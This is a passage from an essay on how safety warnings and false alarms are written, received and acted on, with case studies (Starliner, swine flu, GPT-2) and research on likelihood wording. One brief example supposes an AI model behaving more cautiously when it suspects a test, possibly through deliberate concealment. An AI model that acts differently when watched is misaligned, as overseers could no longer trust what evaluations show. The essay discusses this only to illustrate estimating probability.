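According to The Space Review's summary of the report, some of those involved also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, made a similar point in remarks that appear in Briefly's *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (2025). He contrasted trying to prove that Starliner was safe with ruling it out, and planning on another vehicle, until engineers knew how to make it safe. With the same inconclusive data, the astronauts would probably fly home in Starliner under the first policy but not the second.

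Leaders had reasons to lean towards flying. In its statement on the report, NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched, according to a letter by NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, quoted in NASASpaceflight (2026). Launch dates added to the pressure. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, anyone who raised a problem that would be slow or expensive to fix did so with a launch scheduled within the next six months.

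The critics nevertheless got further than Dunn, Rocha or Lochridge had. NASA's space station, flight operations and technical authority teams pressed their doubts until the agency's governance process required more analysis. NASA brought the Starliner capsule back empty in September 2024. On the way down a different thruster failed, and according to the report, a crew would have died if the one remaining thruster for that axis had also failed. Starliner landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived, but nobody could have known that when NASA decided. The critics' standing in the organisation did not depend on the programme's leaders. Another spacecraft was also available, so caution meant delay and expense but did not strand anyone for good.

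How NASA classified the event also mattered. NASA did not declare a mishap in 2024, and Precourt's panel thought that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who was to decide about the crew's return. In 2026 NASA applied its highest category, "Type A", but readers can learn little from that category alone about how close the crew came to disaster. It covers the loss of Challenger and Columbia but also any accident that costs more than $2 million, and Isaacman had to explain that he was not comparing Starliner to the shuttles, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

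NASA's report blames a "hands-off" contract under which the agency's teams could not require Boeing to resolve their comments on the design, so engineers could raise a concern but had no right to an answer. Zimmerman, in *NASA on Starliner*, argues that the fault lay with Boeing instead, because SpaceX built a working capsule under the same kind of contract. The comparison suggests that loose oversight was not enough to cause the failure, but it may still have contributed, since a good supplier can make up for poor oversight.

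### Which faults could better writing have mended?

One way to tell whether a warning failed because of how it was written or because of who held power is to imagine that the decision maker had read a perfect document, and ask whether anything would have gone differently. The answers below are guesses, some more likely to be right than others.

| Case | What a better document might have changed | What it would have left in place |
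|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Someone would have had a date by which to settle Dunn's rule | Two departments disagreed, and news reached operators slowly |
| Columbia | Managers would have seen that the tests did not cover foam of that size | They thought of foam as routine and believed repair was impossible |
| Titan | Very little | Rush could dismiss the writer and dive without outside approval |
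| Starliner | NASA would have launched with a truer account of the thruster risk | The programme needed a launch, and its leaders had taken a position |

The two kinds of fault look clearly separate only in the Titan case. In the others, they reinforced each other. People softened their warnings because they expected resistance, and managers found the soft wording easy to set aside.

### Experiments on readers who do not listen

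Researchers who study software projects call this resistance to warnings the "deaf effect". Keil and Robey described it in *Blowing the Whistle on Troubled Software Projects* (2001), after studying cases in which managers carried on with projects that auditors had reported were failing. An inquiry can show that managers carried on despite a warning, but it takes an experiment to test whether a different messenger would change their response.

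In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006), participants played a manager who receives bad news about a software project and must decide whether to continue it. When the person who brought the news was less credible, participants saw the news as less relevant and were more willing to continue the project. In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016), participants were more likely to ignore an auditor presented as an opponent than one presented as a partner in the project.

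These decisions were small and artificial. Nobody's career depended on the imaginary software, and a line in a scenario is a poor substitute for a reputation built over years. The results agree with a broader set of experiments. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found that people dislike someone who brings bad news even when that person plainly did not cause it, but dislike them less when they know the messenger meant well. A writer who wants the project to succeed can therefore reasonably say so early on. Readers, in turn, risk dismissing a correct warning because the colleague who raised it seems hostile, or accepting a mistaken one because the colleague seems friendly.

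### Near misses that look like successes

Managers also discount a warning when they have escaped the danger before. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In one scenario, a project manager under time pressure skips a review and does not investigate a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. Each participant read either that the mission succeeded without trouble, that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position, or that the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the loss, although the manager's decisions were the same each time.

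In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm with a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) reports that 75% of those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who had not. Part of that gap may be sensible, since surviving earlier storms gives some reason to doubt the 40% estimate, but a few lucky drives are weak grounds for a difference of 62 percentage points.

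A run of safe flights can be very weak evidence that a fault is low-risk, even though it feels like strong evidence. Suppose managers think it equally likely that a recurring fault destroys a spacecraft once in 100 flights or once in 1,000. They then see 20 flights with the fault and no loss. The chance of 20 safe flights is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, at the higher risk and 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, at the lower one. The record therefore raises the probability of the lower risk only from 50% to about 55%.

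The wording of a near-miss report can change how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that, for hurricanes and other hazards, people who read about a disaster that did not happen became less inclined to protect themselves, while people who read about one that almost happened became more inclined to. A writer who reports a near miss should therefore say what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again. Dunn did this when he pointed out that the Toledo reactor had been running at very low power.

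### News that never leaves the sender

Rocha's unsent email fits a pattern that psychologists have studied since Rosen and Tesser (1970) named it in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information: The MUM Effect*. In their experiment, participants took a telephone message asking someone else to call home about either good or bad news. They passed on the good news more fully than the bad, although they had no part in either.

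Employees who raise concerns often put themselves at risk. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They feared being seen as troublemakers, and many also expected that speaking up would make no difference. The sample is small and relies on memory, but the Starliner interviewee's "Why bother?" expressed the same expectation.

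People also soften bad news instead of withholding it. *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) describes a survey in which software project managers said they biased about 60% of their status reports, twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. If a concern passes through several such people, each may soften it a little, and an executive can receive a reassuring summary even though nobody lied outright.

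### Hospital scripts for speaking up

Hospitals have tried to deal with this by giving staff a script. The best known is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which health workers adapted from the US Navy's submarine service. A nurse who phones a doctor at night might say, "The patient's blood pressure has dropped sharply. He had surgery this morning. I think he is bleeding. You should come at once." The script lets junior staff make a recommendation, which many would otherwise leave out.

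Learning SBAR, a structured communication tool, improves what people say. Marshall, Harrison and Flanagan (2009), in *The Teaching of a Structured Tool Improves the Clarity and Content of Interprofessional Clinical Communication*, randomly assigned teams of final-year medical students to learn a version of SBAR or not. In a simulated emergency, the students who had learned it conveyed about 17 relevant items in a telephone call, and the others conveyed about 10.

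SBAR's benefit to patients is less certain. *SBAR Improves Nurse–Physician Communication and Reduces Unexpected Death* (De Meester et al., 2013) describes a study that trained nurses on 16 wards of a Belgian hospital. After the training, unexpected deaths on those wards fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while unplanned transfers to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8, as one would expect if nurses were calling for help sooner. But the study had no control group, so other changes in the hospital may explain part of the fall in deaths. *Impact of the Communication and Patient Hand-off Tool SBAR on Patient Safety* (Müller et al., 2018) reviews 11 studies. Of 26 patient outcomes, eight improved significantly, eleven improved but were not statistically tested, and most of the rest did not change. Müller and colleagues judged the evidence to be moderate and said that good research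 was scarce.

A script helps less when the obstacle is the person receiving the warning. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, gave some of 71 practising anaesthetists a workshop on challenging colleagues. In a simulated operation that called for them to object, those who had attended the workshop did so no more effectively than those who had not. Participants later said that the barriers included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. SBAR would have improved Dunn's memo by prompting him to make a request to a particular person instead of a general recommendation. But Lochridge had already made the specific request that SBAR is designed to produce, and OceanGate fired him.

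### What accident inquiries leave out

All four inquiries began after something had gone badly wrong, which limits what they can teach us about warnings in general. Suppose engineers write 500 equally worried memos in a year, and five of them concern faults that will kill someone unless managers act. The managers deal with four of the five. An inquiry into the disaster caused by the fifth will find a clear memo that managers ignored, just as it would if they had ignored all 500. The inquiry can explain how that warning failed, but not how often warnings fail or whether the same faults of wording were just as common in memos that worked.

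Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a warning. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Compared with the others, those who had been told judged that ending more likely and the facts pointing towards it more relevant, and they were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them.

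*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) found the same thing in a setting close to that of an inquiry. Participants considered whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who judged the same choice after a flood called it negligent. Warning people about hindsight in the instructions made no significant difference.

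The four warnings were somewhat less clear at the time than they are now. After Three Mile Island, staff at the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, assessed how much information like Dunn's would have helped if it had arrived in time. They called their answer "highly subjective" and could not say with certainty what would have happened. Columbia's engineers wanted pictures, but their own analysis had not found a danger to the flight. Lochridge inspected Titan's first hull, which OceanGate replaced after it cracked. A different hull imploded in 2023, although his objections to the material and the lack of testing applied to both.

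Starliner is a partial exception because nobody died and the cautious side won. But the investigators interviewed people after NASA had brought the capsule home empty. By then everyone knew which side had won, and people who had argued for flying the crew back had reason to remember the meetings differently from people who had argued against it.

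## When have early warnings led to overreaction?

The American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976 was one of the few false alarms that led to an inquiry. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary as the campaign was winding down, asked two Harvard professors how the government had decided on it. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), draws on official files and interviews with many of the people involved.

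### Swine flu, 1976: from 2% to "will"

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died after a forced march. The virus was related to the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. It had spread from person to person on the base, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity, but nobody had found it spreading anywhere else.

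On 10 March 1976, the committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to discuss the new swine flu virus. According to *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on the meeting, most members privately put the chance of an epidemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned these figures at the meeting. Few expected the virus to be as severe as the 1918 flu. If the same odds applied separately to spread and to severity, as some members may have meant, the chance of an epidemic like the one in 1918 was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. The members gave these figures to interviewers after the epidemic hadn't come, so they may have remembered lower odds than they held at the time.

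Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a nine-page memo, which he addressed to the health secretary but wrote for the president. He described "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter. He gave the death toll of 1918 but did not say how likely the new virus was to be as deadly. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer framed three of the memo's four options for the reader to reject. The fourth was to vaccinate 213 million people in three months, for $134 million. Sencer called the situation "go or no go" and gave the government two weeks to decide.

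David Mathews, the health secretary, heard the case on 15 March and asked how probable an epidemic was. "Unknown," replied James Dickson, a health official. The same day, Mathews wrote to the budget director that there was evidence "there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall", and that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans. He presented the epidemic as certain, although most of the experts put the chance at 20% or less and no new evidence had emerged in the previous five days.

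President Gerald Ford called leading scientists to the White House on 24 March. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections, and nobody spoke. Ford immediately announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". One attendee later regretted not saying that the country should wait until it was sure the threat was real.

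### A programme with no place to stop

Sencer's deadline applied only to producing the vaccine, because manufacturers had about two weeks to secure the eggs they grew it in. Vaccination could not start until the summer, so the government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, had asked on 10 March what evidence would make the CDC stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer.

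The CDC had a serious argument against stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, flu took only a few days to make someone ill, and air travel could spread it across the country before clinics were ready. Sceptics in the states later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but that might well have been too slow. Another argument was that the government would be blamed if people died while it held the vaccine back. One official imagined the public learning that the government had made the vaccine and then "put it in the refrigerator".

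There was no second outbreak that summer. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Sencer said afterwards that officials had reconsidered the programme in June, July and December. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg reply that the first two occasions gave Ford no real basis for changing course, because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the original decision. Months without an outbreak should have lowered the estimated risk, but Ford's advisers had no estimate and kept telling him that an epidemic was possible and its probability unknown.

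The US began vaccinating people against swine flu on 1 October 1976 and stopped on 16 December, after more than 40 million had received a dose. The CDC had found a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse or kill. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reports that the CDC knew of 107 cases by then, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and the states spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost another $100 million in payments and legal expenses.

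Stockpiling would have saved little of the original budget, because $100 million of the planned $134 million was for the vaccine itself. But if the government had never used the stockpile, it would have avoided the side effects and the lawsuits. The programme had some benefits, including a much better system for tracking disease, which the CDC used to detect the side effect.

Stating the odds might not have stopped Ford. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and say that the government had decided not to try because the chance was "just two or five percent". With a million lives possibly at stake, that position was reasonable as well as political. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was plainly wrong, given what scientists knew. But low odds could have changed how much the government committed to in March. With a 5% chance of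 an epidemic, it would have had good reason to buy vaccine but much less reason to inject it into 200 million people before anyone saw another case.

### GPT-2, 2019: a cheap precaution and a loud headline

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 did far less harm but is still a standard example of an AI company raising a false alarm. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On 14 February 2019, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam as possible uses.

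OpenAI immediately released a much smaller version of GPT-2. It called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. The announcement included samples of GPT-2's writing but no estimate of how likely misuse was or how much harm it could cause.

Several newspapers and magazines reported that the model was "too dangerous" to release, a phrase OpenAI's announcement did not use. Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making it harder for others to check its work. Some welcomed the attempt to consider misuse before publication, even if they doubted that this model needed it.

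OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University also published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the full model itself in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. That autumn Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used it to send 1,001 comments to a federal consultation on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, more than half of all the comments received. Weiss did this as a demonstration and told the officials about it, but it showed that at least one of the feared uses was practical.

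Critics cite GPT-2 as proof that AI companies exaggerate danger, whether out of sincere worry or for publicity, and say that the episode gave the companies an excuse to keep later models closed. Defenders reply that a nine-month delay did little harm and allowed time to study misuse and to practise a cautious release before a model needed one. Few people had the full model before November, so the lack of misuse until then is weak evidence about its danger. The lack of any obvious wave of misuse afterwards is better evidence and suggests that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, though it doesn't show whether practising a cautious release was worthwhile.

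### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Two well-known cases cannot show how common overreaction is. Hansen and Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency, looked for more by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts. They collected 88 cases in which someone claimed that regulators had acted against a danger that didn't exist.

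They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed some measure against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence means 67 to 95% on the scale they used, which came from climate science. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. The full list breaks down as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
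|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that appears not to apply to humans. Hansen and Tickner think that more research could not have prevented any of the four mistakes, only corrected them afterwards. Such a correction is easier to make when the measure was a label than when it was an injection.

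The figure of four depends heavily on the definition. If every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, the total would be 36. The definition also counts only regulators' actions, so it excludes the British parents who refused the MMR vaccine because of a danger that did not exist, and it would exclude GPT-2. Proving that something is harmless is also very hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

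The study still counts against the view that needless regulation is widespread. Critics of regulation supplied most of the cases and had good reason to choose convincing examples, but more than a quarter of the cases turned out to involve real dangers. The agency had earlier asked industry representatives for examples and received no suitable ones.

The study cannot show how often warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner collected complaints about warnings, so their sample leaves out every warning, right or wrong, that nobody complained about. To measure the rate, someone would have to list all the warnings of some kind in advance and follow each one up. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". They may be right, but they did not count the two in the same set of warnings.

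### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Weather services list all their warnings, so researchers can study how false alarms affect the people who receive them. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings between 1986 and 2004. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more, other things being equal. They also found that false alarms and shorter notice were about equally harmful, so forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to give longer notice, or the reverse.

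Deaths are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done, within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. In the study's regression, a share of false alarms ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. Yet most people had little idea how often their warnings were false. Nearly two thirds rated false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. It is hard to see how a rate people don't notice could reduce their trust, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

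A later survey in the south-eastern United States, reported in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act.

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer advised each participant to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the participant's group. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives detailed results for what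 appears to be the same experiment, with 354 participants.

Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% cut the share of false alarms only from 68% to 53%, and the computer then missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Trust rose slightly even though the advice was worse. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling participants the probability of a freeze along with the advice worked better. At the 20% threshold, it reduced the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991 and made participants more likely to follow the advice.

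The participants were students playing for a few dollars. In every version of the experiment, more than half of the advice to salt was a false alarm, so the results can't show what happens when false alarms are rare, or when fifteen warnings in sixteen are wrong. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms probably weaken later warnings somewhat, but they don't support the fear that one mistake will destroy a warner's credibility.

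How people explain false alarms may matter as much as how many they hear. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true, but 35% described a warning issued without good cause. American forecasters have no official way to tell the public that a tornado warning proved false, or why they issued it. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism. A researcher whose concern proves unfounded can do the same by reporting the result and the original evidence.

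### What made the warnings overshoot?

Ford and OpenAI both publicly admitted that they were unsure, so a general admission of doubt is not enough to prevent overreaction. Sencer's memo did not explain how the "strong possibility" of an epidemic related to the deaths of 1918, and Mathews treated the two as a single prediction. OpenAI listed harms without saying how likely they were, and headline writers chose the most alarming reading. Both warnings described the worst outcome much more clearly than its probability.

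The swine flu programme did more damage mainly because of what Sencer asked for. OpenAI's precaution was easy to reverse, and it came with a date for reconsidering it. Sencer asked for a single decision that covered the purchase of the vaccine and its use on the whole population. He could have separated them without playing down the danger:

> We think the chance of a swine flu epidemic next winter is between 2% and 20%. The chance of one as deadly as 1918 is much lower. Manufacturers need eggs within two weeks, so we ask you to order the vaccine now. We will start vaccinating the public only if there is a second outbreak.

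A real memo would have to say how large that outbreak must be and who would confirm it. Sencer might also have feared that a hostile budget office, or a White House busy with an election, would refuse to act later. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that he could have dealt with this by having a second outbreak start the vaccinations automatically, without another decision from the president.

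## Should likelihood be given in words, numbers or ranges?

Sencer's "strong possibility" of swine flu gave President Ford little information, because one reader could take it to mean 10% and another 60%. Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had met the same problem in 1951, when his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". As Kent recalled in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

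### Fixed scales of words

Kent proposed that analysts tie each word for likelihood to a range of percentages. His list left gaps between the ranges, and he had not studied how readers understood the words, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Later scales also tie words to ranges, but they differ from one another. Ho and colleagues list those of American intelligence, British defence intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

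| Phrase | American intelligence | British defence intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | below 33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | above 90% |

American and British intelligence analysts use different scales to put likelihood into words, and a 40% chance counts as "unlikely" only on the American one. Neither scale has a separate word for a 1 in 1,000 chance, although a writer worried about a catastrophe may badly need one. Anyone who rates a risk "very low", or puts it in a row of a risk matrix, also relies on a scale of this kind.

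Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers interpret the words as it defines them. Ho and colleagues analysed a survey in which people read sentences from an IPCC report, with the IPCC's conversion table available, and estimated the probability that each phrase was meant to convey. Only 27% of the estimates from British participants and 25% of those from Australians fell inside the official range. For example, people read "very likely" as much less than 90%.

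The researchers then built two new scales from how Americans had interpreted the phrases, and between 41% and 50% of the British and Australian estimates fell within the new ranges. Part of the improvement came from wider ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", and at least half of the estimates still fell outside. A fixed scale can stop colleagues from signing a sentence they understand differently, as Kent's colleagues did, but a writer should not count on the reader to apply it.

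### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability, yet one can make readers think of reasons an event will happen and the other of reasons it won't. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that showed this. In one, 301 British residents translated phrases into percentages, giving an average of 19% for "unlikely" and 15% for "a small probability", a difference that could easily be chance. They also had to complete a sentence about a flood with one of two reasons, either that the area was close to the river or that it was far from it. Of those who read that a flood was "unlikely", 91% chose the second reason, compared with 43% of those who read that there was "a small probability" of a flood and 21% of those who read "a small possibility".

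"Unlikely" also suggests disagreement among experts. When a scientist in an imagined television discussion called a 3°C rise in temperature unlikely, 53% of participants thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist used "a small probability". In a later experiment, 802 people read an IPCC forecast about warming of 3°C and guessed how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. They guessed 42 when the forecast used "unlikely", 59 when it used "a small probability" and 62 when it gave the chance as 10–33%.

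It is less clear that the wording changes how worried people are. The 802 participants were about equally concerned whichever version they read, which Juanchich and colleagues had not expected. In their next experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely", but the wording no longer affected perceived agreement when forecasts assumed high emissions.

A safety researcher who writes "it is unlikely that the model is hiding something" therefore invites the reader to think of reasons why it isn't, while "there is a small probability" invites reasons why it might be. A percentage has the same effect as "a small probability", since 79% of those who read "10–33%" thought it drew attention to the warming happening, against 34% for "unlikely". None of these forms is neutral, and "unlikely" is still the right word when the writer wants the reader to set a worry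 aside.

### What numbers do to readers

Intelligence agencies have often avoided percentages because they feared readers would mistake a guess for a measurement and act too boldly on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, with 407 national security officials on two military education programmes and 3,017 members of the public.

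In the first experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,458 members of the public considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces. The other 199 officials considered only a hostage rescue. For instance, some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, while others read that there was a 65% chance of it. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how much they supported the action and how much they would prefer to wait for more information.

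Percentages made people more cautious. Support for action fell by 0.45 points among the public. Among the 199 officials, it fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials, support for action fell by only 0.10 points, which could be chance.

The change of format may not explain all of this. One version described harm to civilians as "unlikely", while the other put it at 35%. Friedman and colleagues cite a review in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. For readers who understood the word that way, the version with numbers described a more dangerous raid. That is a good argument for numbers, since the word would have led those readers to underestimate the risk. By the same reasoning, though, numbers could make readers bolder when the words suggest a higher risk than the numbers do.

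The actions in these scenarios were also risky operations, whereas people who raise a safety concern usually want a precaution. If numbers make executives warier of acting, they could become warier of releasing a model or of paying for the delay, and we cannot tell which from this experiment. It also did not test chances of a few per cent. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment is a closer match in that salting is a precaution, and people decided better when they saw the probability of a freeze.

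### What numbers do to writers

The people who had to produce the numbers had more trouble with them. In the second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, officials and members of the public judged how likely 35 statements were to be true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a scale of seven phrases. The researchers scored each answer by its squared error, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The average of these errors is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

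Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap among the public was 11%, mainly because people who could choose any number chose extreme ones more often. With other ways of converting the phrases into numbers, the gap was between 4% and 8%. It came largely from the weakest performers. In the better half of each group, people who used numbers did about as well as those who used phrases.

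Using words instead of numbers does not prevent overconfidence. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50% every time. Some officials used phrases instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

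The officials were also biased towards believing whichever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the total averaged 110% and was above 100% for 244 pairs.

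Someone writing a safety concern is especially prone to this error because they have spent days thinking about how one danger could be real. Friedman's remedy is to divide the probability among several explanations. The tester from the first section, whose model behaved more cautiously when it mentioned being in a test, could divide 100% among deliberate concealment, the possibility that the riskier prompts also look more like tests, and coincidence in a sample of forty.

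A little training helps. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better), though answering 50% every time would still have beaten both. Friedman also advises officials to move their estimates towards the middle, and to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%. This may suit questions like the one about Boko Haram and ISIS, where one of two answers must be true, but it would be bad advice for speculative catastrophes, because most of the disasters people can imagine never happen.

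These were quick answers to survey questions, and officials presumably take more care over real assessments. But a researcher with a deadline and an odd result may not have much more information than the officials had when they answered the survey.

### When two estimates of 10% call for different action

However the writer expresses likelihood, the reader also needs to know how confident the writer is in the estimate. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, and how much further study could change it.

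Suppose a doctor tells two patients, Ann and Ben, that each has a 10% chance of a serious disease. Ann has had no tests, and her figure is based only on the fact that one in ten people with her symptoms has the disease. Ben has had every available test, and his results still leave a 10% chance. Say the untreated disease does 100 units of harm, while treatment always works but its side effects do 20 units. Treating either patient now would do 20 units of harm to prevent an expected 10, so it isn't worth it.

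For Ann, though, a blood test that adds 1 unit of loss would settle the question. She would then need treatment only one time in ten, so her expected loss would fall from 10 to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. Ann should have the test, and Ben should go home and watch for symptoms. Neither could have worked this out if the doctor had told them only "10%".

Presidents have also had to choose between acting on uncertain intelligence and waiting to learn more. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told George W. Bush that a site in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme. Analysts were almost certain of this, but Hayden gave the judgment "low confidence" because they could not find the rest of the programme. Bush did not attack. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more. Four years later, Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden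 was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 60% to 95%. They had run out of ways to find out, and bin Laden might leave. Obama ordered the raid, although his intelligence was less certain than Bush's had been.

Friedman and Zeckhauser found that officials draw this distinction without training. They gave 223 officials scenarios in which analysts stated a probability and commented on each part of confidence. When the analysts said that further work could change their estimate, support for delay was about 5.2 or 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts agreed. When further work was unlikely to help, support was 5.01 if the analysts disagreed and 4.31 if they agreed.

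The label "low confidence" hides all this, because it fits both Ann's estimate and an estimate that nobody can improve. It is more useful to say how further work could change the estimate, particularly when the writer is asking for time to do that work.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

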